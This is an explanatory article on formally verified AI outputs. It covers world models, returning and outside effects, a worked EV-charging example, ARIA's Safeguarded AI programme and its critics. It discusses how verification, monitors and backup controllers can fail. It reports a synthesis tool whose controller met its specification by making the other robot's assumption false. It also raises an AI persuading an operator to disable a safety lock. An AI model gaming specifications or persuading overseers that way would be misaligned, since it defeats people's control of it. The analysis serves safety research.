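# How verified AI outputs affect parts of the world their safety model leaves out

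## What a verified output guarantees and what it leaves out

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish that a system meets a stated requirement. Chip designers rely on it routinely, and software engineers use it to find bugs and security holes. Over the past decade, researchers have proposed extending it to artificial intelligence (AI). In one version, an AI system proposes a plan, a design, a program or a message, and a separate procedure accepts the proposal only if it comes with a proof that it meets a safety requirement, or a proved bound on the probability that it does. A verified output is a proposal that has passed this check.

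The proof concerns a mathematical description of the world, but the output affects the real world, including operators, markets, bystanders and later users that the description may leave out. Researchers disagree about whether anyone can limit the output's effects outside the description, and much of the disagreement is about what the proof establishes.

### What the proof is about

*Trustworthy AI* (Wing, 2020) writes the oldest form of a verification claim as M ⊨ P, where M is a program or an abstract model of a system, P is a property, and ⊨ means "satisfies". For example, M might be a program with several processes running at once, and P the property that they never all end up waiting for one another. For the many systems that respond to things outside themselves, engineers add a description of the environment, E, and the claim becomes E, M ⊨ P. E makes the assumptions about the environment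 explicit. If the real environment behaves in a way that E rules out, the proof no longer applies.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) lists three inputs to any verifier: a model of the system, a model of its environment and the property to check. The verifier answers yes or no, usually with a counterexample if the answer is no. The paper points out that the method has traditionally succeeded where the boundary between system and environment is well defined, as with device drivers. AI systems often lack such a boundary.

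*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) turned this scheme into a general programme for AI safety with three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the world outside it. The safety specification states which of those effects are acceptable, in the variables of the world model. The verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system or its output satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Without a world model, a verifier could only check how outputs relate to inputs, for example that a medical recommendation has the right format. It could not check whether the recommendation would hurt a patient, because that depends on facts about patients.

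An appendix to the paper gives the formal version. A world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. The set lets the modeller leave some matters open, including human behaviour. A specification ψ takes a policy π (a rule for choosing actions) and a world model m, and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls in a permitted range. Because ψ takes the model as input and not the real world, a policy can score perfectly on a poor model.

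Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this, and a footnote gives a simple way to discount for it. If a proof covers n steps and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, the specification holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For a model with a 0.1% chance of error per day, a proof that covers a year therefore gives a probability of at least about 69%. This bound is valid only if ε is accurate while the output is in use. An estimate made before the output existed can be too low if the output makes the model less accurate.

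Their definition of a guaranteed safe system sets three conditions. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, and the verifier should provide a quantitative guarantee. The world model should cover "all potential future effects" of the system and its surroundings that are "relevant to the safety specification" and, if feasible, overapproximate them conservatively, which means allowing for more behaviour than the real system can show.

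The word "relevant" can allow a model to leave out harms. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model need not be a complete model of the world, and that the right level of detail depends on the specification and the context of use. This is sensible, since nobody could build or check a complete model, but it means that the specification determines what the model may omit. If a specification mentions only collisions, a modeller can leave out noise, land prices and bus drivers' jobs and still meet the definition, provided that none of these affects collisions.

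A broader specification would help, but it would need a broader world model. Dalrymple and colleagues rank specifications on a scale, and the one at the top encodes everything humans might want in every context. No harm would be irrelevant to that specification, so the world model would have to contain every variable that anybody cares about. Their proposed definition of harm has a similar limit. Roughly, an event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default when an alternative event would have led to a better one. The outcomes and their values are parts of a causal model, so the definition covers only losses that the modeller has included.

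### Returning and outside effects

Some notation makes the gap easier to handle. Write the real state of the world as a pair (x, u), where x collects the variables that the world model contains and u collects all the others, the omitted variables. Let a be the verified output. From one moment to the next, the real world changes both parts:

x′ = f(x, u, a)

u′ = g(x, u, a)

The world model does not include u. Leaving probabilities aside, it maps each pair (x, a) to a set m(x, a) of values that x′ may take. The verifier proves that the specification φ(x) holds along every path these sets allow.

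The proof carries over to reality if f(x, u, a) lies in m(x, a) for every u that actually occurs. A model that meets this condition is a sound overapproximation, meaning it allows every behaviour the real system can show, and usually more. Most of the difficulty arises because the condition depends on u, which the model leaves out.

A returning effect occurs when the output changes u, and the changed u then moves x′ outside m(x, a). The proved statement can then be false in reality even though the proof contains no mistake. An outside effect occurs when the output changes u for the worse while x stays within the model's bounds. The proved statement is still true, but somebody is worse off in a way the specification doesn't cover.

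A returning effect differs from an ordinary modelling error because the output itself causes the circumstances that break the model. A heatwave that the modeller forgot can also push x′ out of bounds, but it would have come anyway. With a returning effect, a model can fit all the data from before the output and still fail because of the output. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example when discussing road tests. A million safe miles suggest a failure rate below one in a million, but human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around autonomous cars once they are used to them, and the estimate might then no longer hold. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this against safety claims that rest on testing, but it applies equally to a proof whose world model describes how people drove before the cars arrived. In a footnote, they add that the use of powerful AI is itself likely to create unprecedented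 situations, and that designers should assume it will.

A returning effect violates the third condition, because an omitted variable turned out to be relevant, while an outside effect is compatible with it. In principle, then, a modeller who follows the definition would avoid returning effects. But to judge whether some part of u is relevant, the modeller must already know how it acts on x, and the world model was supposed to supply that knowledge.

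### An invented example: charging 100,000 cars

Here is an invented example, with round numbers for easy arithmetic. A grid operator asks an AI system for a plan to charge 100,000 electric cars. Each car draws 7 kW while charging, other customers draw 500 MW, and the grid can carry 900 MW. The specification requires that the total load never exceed 900 MW. The world model assumes that at most 40% of the cars charge at the same time, which is the highest share in the operator's records. If s is the share of cars charging at once, the load is

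500 MW + s × 100,000 × 7 kW = 500 MW + s × 700 MW.

At s = 40% this comes to 780 MW. The proof succeeds with 120 MW to spare, and the operator implements the plan.

The plan includes a published cheap hour. Owners set their cars to start charging when it begins, so 80% of the cars now charge at once. They draw 560 MW, which raises the peak to 1,060 MW, 160 MW over the grid's limit. The load exceeds the limit once the share passes about 57%. This is a returning effect. The model contains the share s but omits how owners respond to a published price. The plan changed that response, which pushed s above the assumed 40%. The proof is still mathematically valid, since the load does stay at or below 780 MW if no more than 40% of the cars charge at once.

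Now suppose the supplier has to buy expensive power for the cheap hour and spreads the cost over all its customers. Households without cars then pay more for power. This is an outside effect, because bills appear in neither the specification nor the model, and the rise in bills does not by itself change the load. It could have happened even if the share had stayed at 40% and the grid had held. The classification depends on the path an effect takes and can change over time. If the higher price later led those households to run their appliances in the cheap hour, their bills would become part of a returning effect.

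The mechanism behind the overload has been observed in a field experiment. *Electric Vehicles and the Energy Transition* (Bailey, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in Alberta, Canada, with 202 electric cars whose chargers drew a little under 7 kW at their peak. The researchers paid one group of owners 3.5 Canadian cents per kilowatt-hour for charging at home during published off-peak hours. To simulate many cars on one street, they assigned the cars in tens to "virtual transformers" and compared the combined load with a realistic capacity. The payment moved charging out of the evening peak, as intended, but it also made the cars charge together in what the researchers call "shadow peaks". Capacity violations more than doubled compared with peak periods before the experiment. In another group, software staggered the charging, and violations in peak hours fell without a corresponding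 rise off-peak. The transformers were simulated and no verified plan was involved, so the experiment supports the direction of the invented example but not its figure of 80%.

The application is plausible. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI to develop tools for this kind of verification. *ARIA SAGEflex*, a project under that programme, works on AI agents that coordinate flexible electricity use at the edge of the grid. It starts from the observation that learning agents lack safety guarantees, without which grid operators will not adopt them.

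### When an output breaks its own assumption

The charging proof has the form "if the assumption holds, then the load stays within the limit". Logicians write this as A ⇒ G, for assumption and guarantee. The statement is true whenever A is false, so an output can satisfy it by making A false. Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, studied this in reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers from a logical specification.

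Majumdar and colleagues give an example with two robots in a maze of six cells. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners, so it will always eventually clear the narrow middle passage. An obvious solution is to wait for the other robot and take turns. Slugs, a standard synthesis tool, produced a different strategy. Once the other robot has gone to the upper part of the maze, the controlled robot moves into the lower left corner and stays there. The other robot can never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the specification counts as met, even though the controlled robot no longer visits its own two corners. The paper says that such strategies "are not a theoretical curiosity" and that synthesis tools produce them regularly.

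The paper also gives an algorithm that accepts a strategy only if, at every point, the other party can still fulfil its assumption. Its computing time grows no faster than it would without this requirement. The remedy works because the model includes every move of the other robot. But the charging plan would pass the same test, because its world model doesn't connect the published price to the number of cars that charge at once.

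Monitoring during operation covers a little more. Seshia and colleagues want a system to identify the assumptions its safety depends on and check them continuously. Dalrymple and colleagues would add a trustworthy backup that takes over when observations contradict the world model. A meter on the chargers would have shown the share passing 40%, and a backup could have staggered the remaining cars if it acted before the grid reached its limit. The meter would not have measured the bills of households without cars.

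Better proofs don't solve these problems. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) discusses world models written as programs, and describes verification as moving the gap between model and environment more than removing it. If the program reproduces the declared dynamics exactly, planning with it adds no error, and any remaining error is in the specification and in perception, where symbols have to match real things. Ammann, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA's revised programme thesis of May 2026, likewise expects trust to concentrate in the specifications and the surrounding assumptions as proof search gets easier, and describes the guarantees for planning tools as "relative to a formal model". The programme now starts with cybersecurity and still lists energy dispatch as a later domain. One of its open problems is how to mitigate the downsides of AI-assisted research instead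 of leaving them as externalities, which are costs that fall on people outside a transaction. Many outside effects are externalities in this sense.

### Where opinion divides

Seshia and colleagues doubted that a world model could cover everything that matters for a car in rush-hour traffic. They argued that it may be impossible even to define all the relevant variables, and that a model cautious enough to allow for everything would raise too many false alarms to be useful. In a later, more hopeful paper, Dalrymple, Seshia and their co-authors argue that a model can represent its own uncertainty, and that any strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, which a world model at least makes explicit.

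How strongly people and markets respond to an optimized plan also matters. The charging plan could have absorbed a rise in the share from 40% to 55%, but a rise to 60% would have broken it. Some would confine verified AI to narrow technical fields, such as proving theorems or designing circuits, because they think so few people react to these outputs that the omitted effects hardly matter. That view needs evidence too, because theorems and circuit designs also have later users.

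## The case for covering the rest of the world with a cautious model

One way to handle omitted variables is to leave them out of the world model but have the model allow a wide enough range of outcomes that they cannot invalidate the proof. Dalrymple and colleagues base much of their case on this idea, and they hold that the model's predictions need not be precise. For example, a forecast that tomorrow's peak load will be between 600 and 900 MW is vague, but a proof that assumes only that range still applies if the peak falls within it.

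Supporters of the approach argue that a safety proof needs only a sound model of the world, not a complete one. Both terms come from logic. A model is sound if everything it implies about the world is true, and complete if every truth about the world follows from it. On this view, critics who object that the world is too complicated to model are asking for a complete model.

### What soundness requires

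Dalrymple and colleagues define a "sound abstraction" in a footnote. Let X be the set of real states of the world and A a simpler set of abstract states. A function f describes how the real world moves from one moment to the next, and g describes how the model moves. A relation α links each real state to the abstract states that describe it:

f: X → ΔX

g: A → ΔA

α: X → 𝒫(A)

Here ΔX is the set of probability distributions over X, and 𝒫(A) is the set of all subsets of A. The model is sound if

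f ; α ⪯ α ; g

where the semicolon means "and then", and ⪯ means roughly "allows no more than". On the left, the real world takes a step and somebody then describes the result. On the right, somebody describes the starting state and the model then takes a step. Every description that can come out on the left must also be possible on the right. If we leave probabilities aside and let g return a set of abstract states, the condition becomes

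α(f(x)) ⊆ ⋃ g(b), taken over all b in α(x).

If this holds for every step, it holds for any number of steps, because each new step starts from descriptions that the model already allowed. So if no path through the model reaches a forbidden abstract state, no path through the real world reaches a state with that description. Every real state must have at least one description, since otherwise the left side can be empty and the condition holds trivially.

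In the charging example, the real state includes each owner's battery, habits and plans for the evening. The abstract state can be just the number of cars charging. Suppose g allows any count from zero to the number of cars enrolled. The model then contains no prices, habits or neighbours, but it is sound about the count, because nothing owners do could push the count outside that range. In the earlier notation, f(x, u, a) lies in m(x, a) for every possible u, so the modeller does not have to know what u contains.

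The main attraction of the approach is that a wide enough range covers even effects that nobody thought of, which a list of indirect effects may miss. However, it covers only returning effects. The higher bills of households without cars are an outside effect, so a wider range for the number of charging cars does not cover them.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked.

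| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. Assumptions about the world stay implicit in the training data and the implementation. |
| 1 | A trained simulator that works as a black box. |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, which testers can compare with models that people have written. |
| 3 | One or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited. |
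| 4 | Models of real phenomena with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical laws. |
| 5 | None. The specification must hold in every possible world. |

Only Level 4 includes soundness in its definition. An expert audit at Level 3 may find omissions in a model, but it does not prove that there are none. The paper acknowledges that even Level 4 has a gap. Whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that do not follow from physics alone, so somebody has to infer them from data.

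Engineers have written adequate models by hand for aircraft controllers. According to the paper, hand-written models are unlikely to be accurate enough for human users, the world economy and sensitive ecosystems, so those models will probably come from machine learning. One system could also use models of different levels, for example Level 5 for its sensors and a weaker level for social phenomena. Mixing levels is realistic, but it means using the weakest models in the areas where omitted variables are probably most common.

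A learned model can keep everything it needs for its task and still lose a fact that matters for safety, according to *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026). Two histories may lead to the same predicted reward yet differ in the one variable that separates a safe action from a dangerous one. The survey also notes that optimization can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model with a small average error may therefore be quite wrong about the plan an optimizer picks. This is a reason to prefer a sound model to one that is merely accurate on average.

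Dalrymple and colleagues have another reply to the complaint that the world is too complex to model. Many scenarios in which people lose control of AI assume a system that can reliably carry out complicated plans. If such a system is possible, they argue, then sufficiently accurate world models are possible too. This seems right, but the accurate model might exist only inside an AI that nobody can interpret. They also concede that interpretability and accuracy may conflict in models of human behaviour. The argument is also of little help with accidents, such as a charging plan that unintentionally overloads a grid.

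### People as sets of possible behaviours

The paper proposes modelling people nondeterministically. The modeller lists a set of possible behaviours for each person without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier checks the specification for every combination. A behaviour may itself involve chance. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this to a detailed model of human behaviour, because a readable, highly accurate model would amount to an artificial general intelligence.

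Dalrymple's original thesis for ARIA's programme (2024) gives a technical reason not to use probabilities throughout. Some sets of possibilities come with no probability measure, or even a standard starting point for defining one, so a modeller who insists on probabilities would have to make them up.

The charging example suggests a more practical reason. Suppose that each of 100,000 owners has a 40% chance of charging at a given moment, independently of the others. The expected number of cars charging is 40,000, with a standard deviation of about 155. The grid can take 57,142, which is more than 100 standard deviations higher, so under this model an overload is practically impossible. Then the operator announces an hour of cheap electricity. The owners all respond to the same signal, so their choices are no longer independent and the calculation no longer applies. A nondeterministic model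 does not assume independence. It includes the case in which every owner charges at once, so the verifier rejects the plan.

Supporters accept that the approach is less suited to problems where the outcome depends on what individual people do, unless something like the law of large numbers lets the modeller ignore individual differences. But that law applies only if people's choices are at least roughly independent. A published plan gives people a common reason to act, so averages are a poor guide to how they will respond to it.

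The modeller must also choose which behaviours belong in the nondeterministic model's set. If the modeller takes them from records that predate the output, the set may be too small, and the verifier cannot detect this. Some critics doubt that anyone could write down a sound set for human psychology.

### What caution costs and what evidence buys back

The most cautious treatment of the car owners allows any share of them to charge at once. After the other customers' 500 MW, the grid has 400 MW left for charging. At 7 kW per car, the operator can enrol 57,142 cars and has to turn away 42,858 of the 100,000 owners. If the operator can show that the share never exceeds s, the maximum number of cars is

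N = 400,000 kW / (7 kW × s).

A justified bound of 60% allows 95,238 cars into the scheme. That is 38,096 more than without the evidence for the bound, and only 4,762 owners have to stay out.

Such evidence is hard to get. The highest share in the operator's records is 40%, but the records date from before the cheap hour existed. A trial with a published cheap hour would be more informative, although it would directly cover only the owners, prices and seasons in the trial. If the operator enrols 95,238 cars relying on a 60% bound and 80% of them charge at once, the load reaches about 1,033 MW and the grid fails.

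The operator could instead change the equipment, dividing the chargers into ten equal groups and installing a lock that lets at most six groups draw power at the same time. The lock would enforce the 60% bound, so the operator would need evidence about a device instead of evidence about people. Owners could still exceed the bound by bypassing the lock, but checking for that is a narrower task than checking how they respond to prices.

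Even the figure of 57,142 cars rests on a cautious assumption about only one variable. It leaves 6 kW to spare, less than one more car would need, and it assumes that the other customers will use 500 MW. If those customers might add 50 MW by running their appliances in the cheap hour, the maximum falls to 50,000 cars. If the modeller cannot put any limit on their demand, no plan passes, so the guarantee has nothing to apply to.

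The example is also easy to model cautiously. A share cannot exceed 100%, and a charger has a maximum power, so the worst case is bad but finite. Many quantities that depend on people, such as prices, have no such upper limit.

### The virus example

Supporters have used the example of viruses to argue that a sound overapproximation can be manageable even in biology. Predicting exactly how ill a virus would make a particular person would take an impossible amount of measurement and computation. But a virus has to enter human cells to infect anyone. A verifier could therefore check only whether a virus can enter human cells, and reject it if the answer is yes or unclear. This test would be stricter than necessary, and supporters accept that it would exclude some useful gene therapies.

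The reasoning is valid, because if infection requires entry, then no entry means no infection. The model can also leave out many variables, such as the patient's age, the state of the immune system and how crowded the city is, because they matter only after the virus has entered a cell. The model of entry still has to be sound, but it is much smaller than a model of an epidemic.

But the check covers only infection in humans, and the question was about harm. A virus that cannot infect people may still damage crops or livestock, which may leave people hungry. This harm is an outside effect because the statement "this virus cannot enter human cells" remains true. The check also covers only the virus as the designer submitted it. If the virus changes after release, the statement may become false, so the argument needs a further assumption about what can happen later.

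Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a related problem with specifications. A measure that stands in for harm may track it well in ordinary conditions but stop tracking it once a system optimizes for the measure. In this case, if the check is sound, no amount of optimization will produce an approved virus that infects people, at least in the form approved. But the check doesn't cover other kinds of harm, and a designer who looks only at whether a proposal passes has no reason to avoid them.

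The method therefore works well for a harm that requires a step the modeller can check. Infection requires entry into a cell, and a grid overload requires too high a total load. "Harm" in general has no such step, so someone has to name the particular harms first and then find a step that each one requires.

### Monitoring, fallback and limited permission

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest supplementing the model with run-time monitoring, a trustworthy backup, and a time limit on permission to operate.

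The guarantee depends on an assumption, and a monitor can check whether that assumption still holds, as the meter on the chargers would. Monitoring is therefore useful even if the guarantee is real, though some critics think it would be pointless.

A self-driving car whose controller stops working in traffic is dangerous, so the backup must bring the car to a safe state, not just switch the system off. The paper proposes giving the car's backup a smaller set of core requirements and a world model that assumes less about the surroundings. Dalrymple's original thesis describes the same tradeoff for controllers in general, where the backup performs its task less well but its guarantee holds in a wider variety of situations.

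In one such design, the black-box simplex architecture, the verifier checks whether the backup could still bring the system to safety a step or two from now. If not, the backup takes over immediately. The proof is much shorter because it does not have to show that the main controller will stay safe indefinitely, so designers can make that controller as complicated as they like.

The backup needs time to act, though. Suppose the operator enrols all 100,000 cars, the backup takes one minute to pause the chargers, and at most 5,000 more cars can start charging in that minute. The backup then has to step in once 52,142 cars are charging. But the limit of 5,000 is another assumption about people. It is false in the cheap hour, when tens of thousands of cars start charging in the same minute and the grid is already overloaded by the time the meter shows a problem.

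Chargers that start only with the operator's permission would avoid this. The operator could enrol all 100,000 cars and let no more than 57,142 draw power at once. Some owners would have to wait, but the operator would no longer need to predict when they plug in, as long as the other customers stay at 500 MW.

A time-limited permission shortens the period the proof has to cover. When the permission expires, the system shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. If the model has a 0.1% chance of error per day, the specification has about a 97% chance of holding throughout a 30-day permission, compared with 69% for a year. Twelve such permissions in a row lower the chance to about 70%, unless the operator uses each renewal to correct the model with new observations. Renewal also comes too late for effects that are hard to undo. For example, if cheap charging has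 persuaded thousands of households to buy a second electric car, they will still have those cars after the scheme ends.

Supporters also suggest accepting an output only with a proof that it is the unique solution, but this limits what the output can convey and does not make the world model more cautious.

### How ARIA's programme changed

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to try these ideas in practice. In the original thesis, first published in February 2024, Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper", an AI that would understand the real-world consequences of another AI's actions and keep that AI within agreed limits. The plans for indirect effects were ambitious. Dalrymple called for models of "all the causal pathways" by which a deployment might cause harm, and wanted models from different fields to connect, so that a lockdown in an epidemic model would change demand in a power grid model.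 Possible applications included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and infectious disease.

It was more careful about what to attempt first. A suitable early application would be one that scientists already understood in principle, where small differences in starting conditions did not make the predictions unreliable. During the programme, safety specifications would focus on harm from within the system. These restrictions make sense for a first demonstration, but they exclude many of the cases in which an output does harm through people outside the system.

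The programme changed course in November 2025. Dalrymple explained in an interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), that frontier AI models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the machine-learning capabilities the programme had planned to pay for would probably arrive anyway. ARIA cancelled the selection of a team for that work and widened the programme's mathematical toolkit from the control of physical systems to software, hardware and systems of several AI agents. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was now a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections, including those used by power grids and water systems. ARIA (2026) reported in April that he had since handed the programme to Nora Ammann after almost three years in charge.

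Ammann's thesis of May 2026 sets out the new plan in full. The £18 million originally meant for machine learning goes to the toolkit. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, because timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

The thesis treats economies and epidemics as scientific modelling, separately from engineering domains such as energy. Its goal for them is models that are easier to audit and more useful for decisions, "not certified autonomy". This may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency", according to the thesis. A consistent model has no contradictions but can still leave out behaviour that occurs in reality, so consistency alone would not ensure that a safety proof holds in the real world.

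ARIA says it made the change because of the speed of AI progress and the prospects for international agreement. Neither the interview nor the new thesis reports a failed attempt to build a sound model of people or markets, so the change shouldn't be read as an admission of defeat. But it does postpone the hardest test, which is modeling people and markets soundly. A firewall is easier because attackers on the network can reach it only through the data they send, and a cautious model can allow for any data at all. An economic plan has no comparable interface with the people who respond to it.

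The approach already has some practical support in software. Ammann points to HACMS, a programme of the American defence research agency DARPA, in which formally verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter. The Safeguarded AI programme is due to finish at the end of 2027. In May 2026 it still had money to allocate for applications, and Ammann listed as one of its open questions how quickly the methods could move from cybersecurity into other kinds of engineering and decision-making.

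## The case that indirect effects cannot be listed in advance

A modeller needs some idea of the output's indirect effects to choose the ranges in a cautious model, but sceptics argue that nobody can list these effects in advance. If the modeller overlooks one, the proof still succeeds, and nothing in it shows that an effect is missing.

### From proofs about code to claims about the world

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) points out that formal verification works by deduction from fully specified rules. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have no complete rules of this kind, so a proof about an AI system in the physical world can at best be about a rough approximation of that world.

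Among other examples, Dickson draws a comparison with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool to check the lander's software for internal faults. Their proof did not cover the physical landing, or even a defective transistor in the lander's computer. By his figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

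Many of his other examples are about how hard exact simulation is. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He sets too high a standard here, because a sound model need not be exact. For example, a verifier doesn't need to simulate a patient to reject every virus that might enter human cells.

Dickson's chatbot example is harder to answer. Suppose a verifier had to show that nobody could use a chatbot's reply to spread misinformation. The person who receives the reply might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the modeller does not know whose minds to include in the model. Checking that the reply is true would not be enough, since even a genuine photograph can mislead when somebody presents it out of context. The harm depends on what people later do with the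 reply, which the reply alone does not determine.

Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, makes a similar objection. He likes formal verification, and he maintains Hypothesis, a software-testing tool with about a million users. He distinguishes the properties people want, the specification that describes what a system does, the implementation that does it, and reality, with a gap between each and the next. He thinks a world model doesn't close the last gap, because somebody still has to show that the model matches the world: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit." He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means asking what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't.

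Hatfield-Dodds gives the example of a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for machines that make DNA to order. As he reads it, the machine would have to prove that a sequence is safe for humans before making it. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, partly because biologists don't know what much of the RNA in the human body does. A modeller can hardly put a sound limit on how a new sequence interacts with molecules that nobody has described.

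Omohundro has replied that he and Tegmark meant something narrower, that the machine would provably make only sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Such a proof looks feasible, but it covers only what the machine makes. The board would still have to judge, without a proof, what each sequence does after it leaves the machine.

### Proving that a program harms nothing else

A commenter under Dickson's essay supports programs that come with proofs, and thinks it realistic to prove, for example, that a program never writes outside its own memory or never runs two motors in opposite directions at once. Proving everything the program is supposed to do is a more ambitious version of the same task. But the commenter asks how anyone could prove that the program will never send a series of innocent-looking requests that triggers an unknown fault in somebody else's database server.

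To see why this is a different task, let P be the program, i an input and R the relation that the specification requires between inputs and outputs. A proof about what P does has the form

for every input i, R(i, P(i)).

Everything in this statement is available to the verifier. The code of P is known, and the inputs are strings of bytes. Because "every input" includes hostile ones, a proof that P withstands attacks has the same form. A proof that P harms nothing else has to establish something like

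for every system D that P can reach and every input i, D does not enter a bad state on receiving P(i).

The verifier now needs the code of every such D and a definition of a bad state for each. Nobody has this information for the whole internet, and it would be out of date as soon as somebody installed a new server.

Letting D be any possible system doesn't avoid the problem, because then only a program that sends nothing could meet the requirement. For any message w that P can send, somebody could write a server that deletes all its data on receiving w. To get a useful guarantee, the modeller has to restrict D to systems that exist or are likely to exist, which requires the knowledge that was missing in the first place.

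Valid requests trigger the fault in the example, so requiring P to send only valid requests would not help. Verifying the server would help. If its makers prove that it never enters a bad state, whatever it receives, P's designer does not need to know that the server exists. Ammann's post *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) recommends rebuilding critical software this way and cites seL4, a formally verified operating-system kernel, as a precedent.

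For software, this is a good answer, because it moves the proof to the side where the code is available. It does not extend to people, crops or markets, which have no written specification and which nobody can replace with verified versions.

### The challenge about human psychology

Ammann intends the approach for AI systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they might be able to model and exploit human psychology. A commenter on her post, who had done part of a PhD in program synthesis (the automatic construction of programs from specifications), doubted that the approach could handle such systems. The commenter asked how to produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, or a specification that ensures an AI does not exploit it. If the answer was to use such systems only for tasks where a proof could establish that a solution is correct and unique, the commenter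 asked for an estimate of how much economically valuable work that would leave.

A sound model of human psychology is easy to write if it does not have to be useful. One such model is that a person who reads the AI's output might do anything a person can do. In the charging example, suppose the operator can switch off the lock that limits how many chargers run at once. Under this model, the operator might do so after reading the plan, so the verifier has to reject every plan that relies on the lock.

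To accept some of these plans, the modeller must exclude some reactions, for example by assuming that no plan could persuade an operator to switch off the lock. A sound model has to cover every plan the AI could propose, so this assumption would need more support even if experiments showed that operators almost never switch off the lock after reading ordinary plans. An AI that searches for persuasive wording may find some that no experiment tested.

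The designers could instead put the lock out of the operator's reach. The safety model can then allow for any reaction by the operator, because no reaction can switch off the lock. This is a sensible precaution, but it controls only one consequence of the operator's behaviour. The operator could still give a colleague bad advice or sell the charging records.

Even a perfect prediction of human behaviour would not settle which influences count as exploitation, so providing the requested specification is a separate difficulty. A true warning and a clever lie can both persuade a driver to take another road. To distinguish them, the specification would need to describe not only the driver's route but also what the driver knew, what the AI withheld, and perhaps whether the driver would have approved of being influenced in that way.

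Ammann concedes part of this. She does not consider the approach promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that a formal specification of safety seems intractable. She thinks it suits electrical grids, supply chains and research processes better. Excluding chatbots removes the hardest cases, but human psychology still matters elsewhere, since people also read and react to a charging tariff.

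Hatfield-Dodds had complained about this kind of argument in the same discussion. He wrote that advocates point to closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and to the dangers of near-future AI in general when they argue that guarantees are important, though he acknowledged that these are often different advocates. He also called it "risible" to claim that sound overapproximations can be feasible without being vacuous, and asked for a demonstration project. His complaint does not count against a verified grid controller, but it does mean that success with one would be weak evidence that the same method can contain an AI that is good at persuasion.

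### The ramification problem

Researchers in logic-based AI have worked for decades on a formal version of this difficulty. A planning program needs a description of what each action does, and writing one raises three problems.

| Problem | What is hard to state | Example from the charging plan |
|---|---|---|
| Frame problem | Everything an action leaves unchanged | Announcing a cheap hour does not alter the grid's capacity. |
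| Qualification problem | Every condition an action needs in order to work | The announcement works only if the network is running, the owners' apps are up to date, and so on. |
| Ramification problem | Every indirect effect of an action | The announcement leads owners to charge at the same time. |

John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described the frame problem in 1969. A model with 100 actions and 1,000 facts might need up to 100,000 statements, nearly all recording that an action leaves a fact unchanged. The usual solution is a persistence rule, under which a fact keeps its value unless some law in the model changes it. The ramification problem is then to decide which facts an action changes without its description mentioning them.

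Fangzhen Lin's example of a suitcase, from *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (1995), shows why this is harder than it looks. The suitcase has two latches and a spring that opens it when both latches are up. At the start, latch 1 is down, latch 2 is up and the suitcase is closed. Somebody then flips latch 1 up. An obvious way to describe the spring is a state constraint, which is a condition that every possible state must satisfy:

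up₁ ∧ up₂ → open

Here ∧ means "and", and → means "if … then". With latch 1 up, there are four combinations for the rest:

| Latch 2 | Suitcase | Constraint | Changes apart from latch 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Closed | Violated | None |
| Up | Open | Satisfied | Suitcase opens |
| Down | Closed | Satisfied | Latch 2 drops |
| Down | Open | Satisfied | Both |

A planner that minimizes changes discards the last combination because it involves more changes than necessary. The remaining possibilities are that the suitcase opens, or that it stays closed and latch 2 drops by itself. Nobody who has used such a suitcase expects latch 2 to drop, but the constraint permits it. In logic, "if both latches are up, the suitcase is open" is equivalent to "if latch 1 is up and the suitcase is closed, latch 2 is down". The constraint doesn't specify which of these facts causes the other.

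Lin added that information with a causal rule:

up₁ ∧ up₂ → Caused(open, true)

Anything caused to be true is true, nothing is caused unless the laws require it, and facts persist unless something causes them to change. After the flip, no law causes latch 2 to drop, so it stays up. Both latches are now up, which causes the suitcase to open. The unintended conclusion no longer follows, because a closed suitcase does not cause a latch to drop.

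Norman McCain and Hudson Turner reached the same result in *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (1995) by treating causal laws as rules that allow inference in one direction only. Let S be the set of facts before the action, E the action's direct effects and S′ a candidate for the set of facts afterwards. They accept S′ if

S′ = C((S ∩ S′) ∪ E)

where S ∩ S′ contains the facts that stayed the same, ∪ combines them with the direct effects, and C adds every fact that follows under the causal laws. Each fact in the new state must therefore be a direct effect, have persisted, or follow from such facts.

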